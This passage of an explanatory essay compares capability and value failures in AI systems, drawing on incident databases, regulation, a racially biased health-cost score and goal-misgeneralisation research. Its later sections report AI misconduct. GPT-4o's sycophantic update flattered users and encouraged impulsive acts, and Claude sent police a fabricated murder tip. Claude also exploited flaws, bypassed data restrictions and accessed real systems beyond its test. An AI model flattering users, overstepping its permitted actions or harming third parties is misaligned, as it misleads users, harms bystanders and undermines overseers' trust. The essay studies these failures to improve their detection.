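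The entry also states as fact that the assessments were discriminatory and that the errors affected legal decisions, although the Dutch authorities had established neither.

Incident 197 in the AIID covers the Facebook bug that stopped the demotion of harmful posts. Its title puts the capability failure, "Failure of Ranking Algorithm", before the harmful content that people saw, probably because its sources did. The leaked internal report called the bug a ranking failure, and the press repeated the phrase. Two entries are too few to establish which flaw databases usually emphasise, but the wording of both stays close to what the public sources emphasised.

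The Facebook entry exists because somebody leaked the internal report. Sahar Massachi, a former member of Facebook's Civic Integrity team, asked The Verge how we would even know when a powerful platform has an accidental fault like this.

Neither database has a separate field for how long a fault went undetected. The relevant dates are in the underlying reports:

| | Fault begins | Somebody notices | Public finds out |
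|---|---|---|---|
| OxRec | 2018 | 2025 | February 2026 |
| Facebook demotions | 2019 | October 2021 | 2022, after the repair |

AIID editors choose one main date for each incident, preferably the day the harmful event happened or, for a continuing problem, the day harm first occurred. The submission form also has a field for when each source was published, but not for when anyone discovered the failure. Editors can explain a gap in an optional note.

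The AI Incident Database's *Apps and Summaries* page charts "reporting lag", the time from the incident date to the first published report. The lag combines the time a fault went unnoticed with the time an organisation kept it private. OxRec's lag would be about eight years if the incident were dated to 2018, and nobody knew about the fault for roughly seven of those years. The Facebook bug's lag would be about half a year if an editor dated it from October 2021, when engineers noticed it.

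*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* proposes a statistical correction for reporting delays, which it describes as lasting days to months. The correction might work for accidents involving driverless cars, but it could not correct for a fault that stays hidden for seven years, because recent faults of that kind have not yet appeared in the data.

Entries also contain too little detail for much analysis. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) finds that the databases mostly hold high-level information. In a pilot described in MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts read the reports on ten AIID incidents and rated the severity of the harm. Their agreement was 0.31, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The MIT team thinks incomplete reports were one reason for the low agreement.

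### How many known failures were silent?

*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, August 2026) tries to count silent failures directly. It examines 50 failures, 36 of which come from public sources such as court documents, regulatory filings, company post-mortems and the press. Bajaj classed 19 of the 36 (53 percent) as silent, meaning that no alert went off and people found the failure through an audit, a manual review or a complaint. The other 14 are synthetic cases that Bajaj composed from anonymised patterns of failure in businesses, although all 50 are described as "real-world" in the abstract.

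The paper distinguishes two reasons monitoring can miss a failure. In incidental blindness, the available data would have revealed the failure, but nobody had installed the right monitor, as with the app store's stale table. In structural blindness, no calculation from the available signals could distinguish the failure from normal operation. The magazine that dropped its crossword has this problem until its readers' renewals come due. A team can fix incidental blindness by adding a known check, but fixing structural blindness requires a new source of information, such as human judgements of the output. Bajaj considers most of the deployment failures in three of the paper's six categories incidental, but gives no count.

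The boundary between structural and incidental failures depends on what counts as an available signal. Bajaj's example of structural blindness is a bug in a widely used program for training language models. The program used one average where the formula called for a separate value for each piece of text. Training appeared to go normally, and a contributor found the mistake by comparing the code with a published specification. By that standard, OxRec's swapped formulas were also a structural failure, but they were an incidental one if the published formulas count as an available signal.

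The figure of 53 percent has several weaknesses:

- Five of the 19 silent cases belong to a category, failures of evaluation, that the paper treats as silent by definition. Without that category, 14 of 31 cases were silent, or 45 percent.
- Bajaj defines a silent failure as one that people discover weeks to months later, but gives a median detection time of 72 hours for the public cases. If more than half of them had taken weeks, the median would be weeks too.
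- One person chose and labelled the cases. A second expert labelled 20 of them and agreed every time, but only about the category of failure, not about whether it was silent.
- Bajaj presents the cases as failures of language models in production, but they include Horizon, the British Post Office's accounting system, which dates from 1999.

Synthetic cases can't confirm a pattern in real ones, because an author composed them. Bajaj nevertheless argues that the finding is robust because adding the synthetic cases barely changes it, to 52 percent.

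Even a perfectly labelled set would not show how common silent failures are, because silent and loud failures have different chances of becoming public. Dividing the number of known cases by the chance of publicity gives the number of actual failures behind them. With Bajaj's 19 silent and 17 other cases, different assumptions lead to very different answers:

| Assumption | Chance that a silent failure becomes public | Chance that another failure does | Implied share of silent failures |
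|---|---|---|---|
| Silent failures mostly stay hidden | 1% | 10% | 1,900 of 2,070 = 92% |
| Both are equally likely to become public | 5% | 5% | 380 of 720 = 53% |
| Silent failures attract more publicity | 10% | 2% | 190 of 1,040 = 18% |

The first assumption seems the most likely, since nobody can publicise a fault that nobody has found. But the third could also be true, because reporters are more likely to cover a fault that affected people for years than a two-hour outage. The sample is also so small that, even if the 36 cases were chosen at random, chance alone would leave a range of about 37 to 68 percent.

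The study shows that people often discover publicly known failures without an alert, but it can't show how often this happens with ranking models.

### Would reporting duties bring hidden failures to light?

Two duties in the EU's AI Act could reveal hidden failures in high-risk systems, such as tools for recruitment or criminal justice. Article 72 requires providers, the organisations that supply these systems, to collect and analyse data on each system's performance throughout its lifetime. Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to national authorities.

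The timetable is the same as for the Act's accuracy rules. It starts in August 2026, but the Commission's proposal would move the start to December 2027 at the latest, or to August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Older systems intended for public authorities have until August 2030, unless their design changes significantly before then. A risk tool that a probation service already uses could therefore stay outside both duties for years.

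Monitoring under Article 72 should reveal a gradual loss of accuracy if the provider measures accuracy properly. But Mengesha and colleagues point out that the article doesn't specify how to analyse the data. A provider could track response times and average scores and still miss a fault like OxRec's. To measure accuracy, the provider also needs data on outcomes, such as who reoffended, which only its customers might have.

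Article 73 is less likely to apply. The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A drop in accuracy would count only if it led to one of these harms, and the provider must report the incident once it has established at least a reasonable likelihood that its system was responsible. Wrong risk scores that affected people's sentences might qualify as a breach of fundamental rights obligations, but the OxRec case shows how hard such an effect is to prove.

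Even if a provider reports an incident, the public may not hear about it. Mengesha and colleagues note that the authorities have no mandate to combine or publish these reports. They found AI-specific reporting laws only in the EU, California and New York as of May 2026. The two American laws cover only a few developers of the most advanced AI models.

The rules for medical devices cover slow declines somewhat better. In the United States, manufacturers must report to the Food and Drug Administration when a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury. They must also report a malfunction that would be likely to contribute to one if it happened again. A malfunction includes a failure to meet the performance claims on the device's label, so a model that has fallen below its stated accuracy could qualify even if nobody has been hurt. The agency publishes these reports in a searchable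 database.

EU medical device law goes further by expressly defining an incident to include a deterioration in performance. Manufacturers must report serious incidents individually, and must also report a statistically significant increase in less serious ones if it could change the balance of a device's benefits and risks. Of all these duties, this last one comes closest to covering a gradual loss of accuracy.

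All of these rules depend on somebody measuring performance. Suppose a hospital treats 200 sepsis patients a year, and its model gives timely warnings for 120 of them. After a change in the patient records, that number falls to 100. The model now misses 100 patients instead of 80, but no doctor can tell which 20 it would previously have caught, so each death looks like an ordinary miss. Doctors who report individual cases will probably never report the decline, but a yearly count of warnings and sepsis cases might reveal it. If regulators don't class the model as a medical device, the device rules don't apply to it.

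Carnegie Mellon University's *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice* (2026), a presentation for a US government workshop, suggests a mandatory federal repository and a channel through which engineers could report failures anonymously. The channel would help with faults engineers know about, like Facebook's, but not with ones nobody has noticed, like OxRec's before 2025. The presentation also suggests compiling a database of AI systems before any incident occurs, which would at least give inspectors a list of models to test.

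## How does catching a capability failure differ from catching a value failure?

Measuring how well a system does its specified task can reveal a capability failure but not a value failure. To catch a value failure, someone has to compare the system's results with the task's intended purpose, which often nobody has recorded.

### The contrast in symbols

A capability failure makes a ranking worse at meeting its specified target, so measuring performance against that target can reveal it. In a value failure, the ranking does well on its specified target but poorly on the one people should want, so the same measurement looks good.

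Suppose a clinic can offer extra nursing to three patients. It specifies a model that picks the three who will cost the most next year, and these turn out to be patients A, B and C. But the clinic should want to help the three sickest patients, who are A, D and E.

| Ranking | Top three | P: share of the costliest three found | V: share of the sickest three found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate cost model | A, B, C | 1.00 | 0.33 |
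| Cost model with scrambled data | B, F, G | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| Accurate model of sickness | A, D, E | 0.33 | 1.00 |

P is perfect for the model with the value failure, and equally low for the scrambled model and the model that finds everyone who needs help.

The total loss of value has two parts:

V(best) − V(actual) = [V(best) − V(target met)] + [V(target met) − V(actual)]

V(target met) is the value of a ranking that meets the specified target perfectly. The first bracket is the loss from choosing the wrong target, and the second is the loss from failing to meet the specified target. The scrambled model's total loss is 1.00, with 0.67 from the choice of target and 0.33 from the bad data. Repairing the data would recover only the 0.33. The second bracket can be negative, because a model that misses a badly chosen target may help the right people by accident.

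### A health score that predicted cost instead of need

Many US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and more appointments. Places are scarce, so the health systems use commercial ranking models to choose patients. By industry estimates, such models score roughly 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one of the most widely used models.

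The study used the records of primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015, 6,079 of them Black and 43,539 White. The model used one year of a patient's insurance claims, but not race, to predict total medical spending in the next year, so spending was a proxy label for need. For its programme, the hospital automatically identified patients with scores above the 97th percentile and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

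The score predicted spending well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients later had costs of $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5 percent, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059.

The model ranked equally sick people differently by need. At the 97th percentile of its scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26.3 percent more than the 3.8 among White patients. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

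The gap arose because less money was spent on Black patients' care. Among people with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients' care cost an average of $1,801 less per year. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest reasons including difficulty seeing a doctor because of transport, jobs and child care, lower trust in the health system, and discrimination. A model that predicted spending accurately would inevitably give many sick Black patients scores that were too low.

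To estimate the effect on enrolment, the researchers simulated a fairer list by replacing healthier White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally sick. The share of Black patients above the threshold rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. A real model would probably not raise the share that much, because the simulation used health outcomes from the year the model had to predict.

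A more realistic comparison comes from three new models that the researchers trained in the same way on different labels. The table shows how much of each outcome fell to the 3 percent of patients with the highest scores:

| Label used in training | Total costs | Avoidable costs | Active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
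| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label from total costs to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients among the highest scorers. The cost model was still useful for finding sick people. Its top 3 percent of patients had 10.5 percent of all active chronic conditions, three and a half times the share expected in a random 3 percent. That was 29 percent less than the model trained on conditions achieved, but someone who checked only whether high scorers were sick would not have noticed the problem.

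The researchers contacted the manufacturer only after they had finished their study. When they shared their findings, the manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients across the country and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cautions that the original study covered one algorithm at one medical centre. The manufacturer's result makes that limitation less serious for this algorithm, but it does not cover models from other companies.

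### Where the distinction comes from

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) draw a similar distinction between failing at a task and succeeding at the wrong one in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They studied agents that learn by trial and error to maximise a reward and then face a setting unlike their training. An agent with a capability generalisation failure does nothing sensible there, while one with goal misgeneralisation still acts competently but towards the wrong goal.

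*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* uses CoinRun as its main example. In this video game, an agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and gets a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. They counted it as a capability failure if the agent died or got stuck, and as goal misgeneralisation if it missed the coin but reached the end. Putting the coin in random places in just 2 percent of training levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralisation.

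Their formal definition of goal misgeneralisation compares two explanations of the agent's path, τ. The probability p_agt(τ) is how likely the path would be if the agent were pursuing some reward, averaged over many possible rewards. The probability p_dev(τ) is how likely it would be if the agent were following a rule with no goal. Goal misgeneralisation occurs if the agent earns little of the intended reward in the new setting and, on average, p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ).

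Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, extended the idea to any learning system and added the condition that the system must be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting. They provisionally count a system as capable of a task if a better prompt or a little further training would make it do the task well.

Goal misgeneralisation is not quite a value failure. In CoinRun, the specification was right, and the agent's reward fell once the coin moved, which lowered P. Measuring the reward in the new levels would have revealed the problem. The health score kept a high P throughout its use because the specification itself targeted cost. Shah and colleagues treat flawed specifications as a separate problem, but in both cases a competent system pursues something other than what people want.

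### What a checker needs, and who is likely to notice

To detect a capability failure, a checker needs the specification and either the correct output or the recorded outcomes. The published formulas were enough to expose OxRec's swap. Detecting a value failure requires evidence about V that does not come from the label. Obermeyer and colleagues had such evidence in diagnoses and laboratory results linked to the scores. Even these are imperfect, because people who rarely see a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses.

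Comparing rival products would not have helped. The Society of Actuaries had evaluated the ten most widely used models, including this one, by how accurately they predicted cost. A careful buyer who relied on that evaluation would have chosen the model that best predicted cost, which was the wrong task.

An auditor who calculated only the impact ratio, which compares groups' selection rates, might have wrongly concluded that the model disadvantaged White patients. Black patients made up 11.9 percent of the sample but 17.7 percent of those above the 97th percentile. The selection rate for White patients was therefore about 0.63 times the rate for Black patients, well below the four-fifths limit.

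*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* proposes comparing labels before choosing one, using a metric called AEquity that compares how well models can learn from different groups' data. For high-risk patients, the metric differed between Black and White patients by 0.47 when the label was total costs, but the difference was not statistically distinguishable from zero when the label was chronic conditions. However, the metric can only compare labels that someone has already thought of.

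Few people could notice the problem during ordinary use. A patient left out of the programme could not see who had got in. Doctors knew their own patients, but they corrected very little. Of the patients who eventually enrolled, 19.2 percent were Black. If the hospital had drawn the same number at random from each band of scores, the share would have been 18.3 percent, a difference well within chance. If it had picked the people with the highest predicted number of chronic conditions in each band, the share would have been 26.9 percent.

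The child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County worked around wrong scores much better than doctors did. The screeners could check a score against the same family's records, whereas a doctor would have had to know how sick other doctors' patients were. This difference in what they could check may explain the gap better than whether the failure was one of capability or value.

### Do the errors look different?

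Value failures may produce consistent errors, unlike the scattered errors of capability failures. Shah and colleagues give an example in which the consistent errors are worse. An agent learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully and kept losing points, whereas an agent that did nothing or moved at random would usually have scored 0 or 1.

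Ranking models don't always follow this pattern. The health score was much better than a random ranking at finding sick people, so its value failure did less harm than a random ranking would have. OxRec's swap was a capability failure, but its errors were very regular, since it raised everyone's score in one group and lowered everyone's score in another.

Who the errors affect is a better clue to the type of failure than how regular the errors are. A value failure should be worst for people whose proxy label differs most from the outcome that matters, such as patients who need a lot of care and receive little. If the cause is a coding fault, there may be no social or medical reason why some people are affected and others aren't.

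### When a more accurate model does more harm

Better data and methods usually reduce a capability failure, but they can make a value failure worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) makes this point about agents that plan by predicting the results of their actions. Better predictions help such an agent act competently, but if its measure of success is biased, they also help it pursue the wrong goal more effectively.

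Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, show that the same thing can happen with risk scores. Suppose a court wants to rank people by future offences but trains its model on future arrests. Police catch half of all offences in the north of a city and a quarter in the south, and people in both areas commit an average of four offences a year. Two people each had two arrests last year:

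| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Arrests last year | 2 | 2 |
| Estimated offences last year | 2/0.50 = 4 | 2/0.25 = 8 |
| Expected offences next year, halfway back to the average of 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Expected arrests next year | 4 × 0.50 = 2 | 6 × 0.25 = 1.5 |

A model that uses only past arrests gives the two people the same score. Adding their area as an input improves its prediction of arrests, but the model then ranks the northerner higher, although the southerner will probably commit more offences.

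Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove a general condition for this. Let Y be the true outcome, X the features already in the model and Z the extra feature. Let S be the best prediction of the proxy from X alone, and F the best prediction from X and Z together. Then:

E[(F − Y)²] − E[(S − Y)²] ≥ −2 × E[Cov(F, Y | X)]

The left side is how much the extra feature increases the average squared error on the true outcome. Cov(F, Y | X) measures whether the fuller model's predictions rise or fall with the true outcome among people with the same X. If this covariance is negative on average, the right side is positive, and adding the feature makes predictions of the true outcome worse. If the proxy label differs from the true outcome only by independent noise, more information generally helps.

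The researchers also tested the idea on a public version of the data from Obermeyer and colleagues. They trained one model to predict costs from 150 features and a second to predict them from 128, excluding past spending and demographics. At every programme size they tried, the 128-feature model enrolled more patients with at least three chronic conditions and more Black patients. To protect privacy, the public data contain synthetic values that imitate the real ones, so the gains might differ in a hospital.

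Applying the rule requires some knowledge of the true outcome, which the team usually lacks. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest collecting it for a small sample or testing a range of plausible assumptions about it. In their criminal justice data, they had to simulate offences because nobody records the ones that never lead to an arrest.

More capability can also reduce both kinds of failure. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies agents that propose their own targets and then evaluate them. An agent that judges more accurately which targets it can reach acts more competently and is less likely to favour a bad target. An ordinary ranking model does not propose or evaluate targets, because people choose its label before training begins.

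### Repairing the model or changing the target

Engineers can repair a capability failure by correcting the code, the data or the model until performance on the existing target recovers. To repair a value failure, someone has to choose a new target and justify it.

The technical fix can be easy. For the health score, the researchers and the manufacturer kept the same patients, features and training process, but replaced future cost with an index that combined predictions of health and cost. The excess of chronic conditions among Black patients fell by 84 percent, from 48,772 to 7,758. This also fits the test that Shah and colleagues propose, since a little retraining was enough to make the system do the intended task much better.

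The choice of index was harder to settle by measurement because somebody had to decide how much cost should still count. The manufacturer's original choice had some logic, since the programme was partly meant to save money and the most expensive patients might have offered the largest savings. But Obermeyer and colleagues cite evidence that such programmes don't reduce costs overall. The programmes mainly prevent medical crises, while spending on primary care and help at home goes up.

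The Dutch probation service repaired OxRec's swapped formulas within months, but whether to use the neighbourhood score was still undecided in March 2026.

### Two chatbot failures in 2025

Two incidents in 2025 are a useful test of the distinction, although they involved language models such as Claude and ChatGPT rather than ranking models. One was mainly a capability failure and the other mainly a value failure.

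In August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude reported worse or inconsistent answers. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), this looked like normal variation at first, but three separate bugs were intermittently lowering the quality of answers. Anthropic's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), records that the company had identified the causes and put mitigations in place by 12 September, and declared the incident resolved on 17 September. The system's aim had not changed, but the bugs made its answers worse than the models could give.

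Even a test that measures the right thing can easily miss an intermittent fault. Suppose a model normally answers 80 percent of 500 test questions correctly, and a bug ruins 5 percent of all answers. The expected score falls to 76 percent. The difference between the scores on two such tests has a standard error of about 2.6 points, so a 4-point drop could well be chance. With 5,000 questions, the same drop would be almost five standard errors. But a test of any size will miss the bug if it runs on servers that don't have it.

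OpenAI's failure was different. On 24 April 2025, it began releasing an update that made GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, much more sycophantic. As well as flattering users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive acts. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed review. OpenAI trains its models by rewarding answers that score well on several signals. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the new signal and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

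Tests on stored examples generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt "slightly off", but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before release. It released the update because of the good results, despite the testers' doubts, and later called this "the wrong call".

A larger A/B test would probably have made OpenAI's mistake with GPT-4o more likely, because it would have made the company more confident that people liked the answers, which they did. OpenAI needed to test whether the answers were honest or good for users. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on its user forum, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

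OpenAI recognised the problem by 27 April, two days after completing the release, and began restoring the old version the next day. Anthropic's users waited much longer for an explanation. OpenAI's value failure was easier to notice because the change was sudden and visible in ordinary conversations. Anthropic's capability failure was intermittent, and any single bad answer could have been bad luck.

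### Hidden for months in 2026

Users again helped expose a capability problem in April 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that heavy users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had complained about its performance for some time before the company published an explanation. An executive at the chip maker AMD called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks". Some users said they had cancelled their subscriptions.

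In other cases, no user saw what happened. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes how this happened during an automated test in which the model had to think up and carry out tasks on random web pages. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that the instructions forbade it to create accounts, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but did not rule out filling in forms.

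Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found a false murder tip in its logs on 28 September, 72 days after Claude sent it to the police. The police, whose system had marked the tip as spam, called the delay unacceptable. A count of completed tasks could have recorded the tip as a success, so this was largely a value failure. But a false murder tip is arguably destructive, in which case Claude also broke its instructions.

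Anthropic disclosed the case on 9 October, along with others in which Claude had exploited a software flaw or worked around data restrictions. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of the known cases as minimal.

An earlier search at Anthropic shows how hard it can be to find such cases. The company's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests of hacking skill in which Claude gained unauthorised access to real systems. The instructions said that the model was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. This was a fault in how the test was implemented, while the model was competently doing the sort of task the test was for.

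Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. Staff came across these in August while preparing material for METR, an outside evaluation group, and found a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts. Software picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

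| Failure | Main kind | Begins | Somebody notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs in Claude | Capability | By August 2025 | Users from August 2025; causes known by 12 September |
| Sycophantic GPT-4o | Value | 24 April 2025 | By 27 April 2025 |
| False murder tip | Mostly value | 18 July 2026 | 28 September 2026 |
| Fourth hacking incident | Mixed | January 2026 | August or early September 2026 |

In these four cases, the kind of failure does not predict how long it took to catch, though four cases are too few to establish a rule. The two failures that stayed hidden longest occurred in automated tests, where the only evidence was in logs that nobody had read closely.

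### Where the two kinds overlap

Bias can come from either kind of failure. Rotterdam's welfare model had very few young people in its training data, so its poor predictions for them were at least partly a capability failure. The health score predicted cost well for both racial groups but was biased because cost was the wrong target. Checking calibration on the label separately for each group can help distinguish the two failures. Poor calibration for one group means the data or the model needs work. If the model is well calibrated for a group that is still disadvantaged, the label may be the wrong target.

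Measures of accuracy also involve value judgments, because which of two models is more capable can depend on how much weight each kind of error gets. Suppose one medical model misses 10 sick patients and raises 40 false alarms, while another misses 20 and raises 10. The second makes fewer errors, 30 compared with 50. But if missing a sick patient is five times as bad as a false alarm, the first model does better, with a weighted total of 90 compared with 110.

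Raji and colleagues want people to ask whether a system works before they debate its ethics, but they run into this problem when they define "works". Defining it as fitness for the intended use is incomplete, because some intended uses are impossible. Meeting the vendor's claims is not enough, because the vendor may have specified something that does not solve the problem at hand. Meeting everyone's expectations is too broad, because it brings in all the ethical questions the definition was meant to set aside.

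The same fault can also change category depending on which specification a checker uses. Obermeyer and colleagues describe the health score's stated goal as predicting complex health needs. The score ranked equally sick people differently, which was a capability failure by that goal but a value failure by its training label, since the score predicted that label as trained. GPT-4o is similar, since OpenAI's published model rules explicitly discouraged sycophancy while the training rewards encouraged it. Facebook's demotion bug was mixed in another way, because the model could predict engagement correctly while the finished feed broke the company's own rules.

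Langosco and colleagues warn that capability failures are hard to separate from goal failures in supervised learning, where a model learns from labelled examples, as most ranking models do. An agent in a game visibly runs towards something, but a ranking model only produces scores. Poor learning and a misleading label can both lead to the same wrong order.

Given these objections, not all failures fit into one of two exclusive groups. Checking whether a system meets its written target is still different from checking whether that target serves its purpose. Even an accurate measurement of cost or thumbs-up ratings cannot show whether either was the right thing to pursue. The remedies also still differ, because better code cannot decide how much cost should count in a health score. Greater capability can make a value failure worse, but does not always do so.

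The other differences are weaker. Outsiders found the value failure in the health score, but ordinary users quickly noticed the one in GPT-4o. Consistent errors can come from a bad target or from two swapped formulas. An organisation that sees a strange pattern in its rankings therefore has to check whether the model predicts its label correctly and whether the label fits its purpose. It can do the second check only if somebody wrote the purpose down separately from the label.
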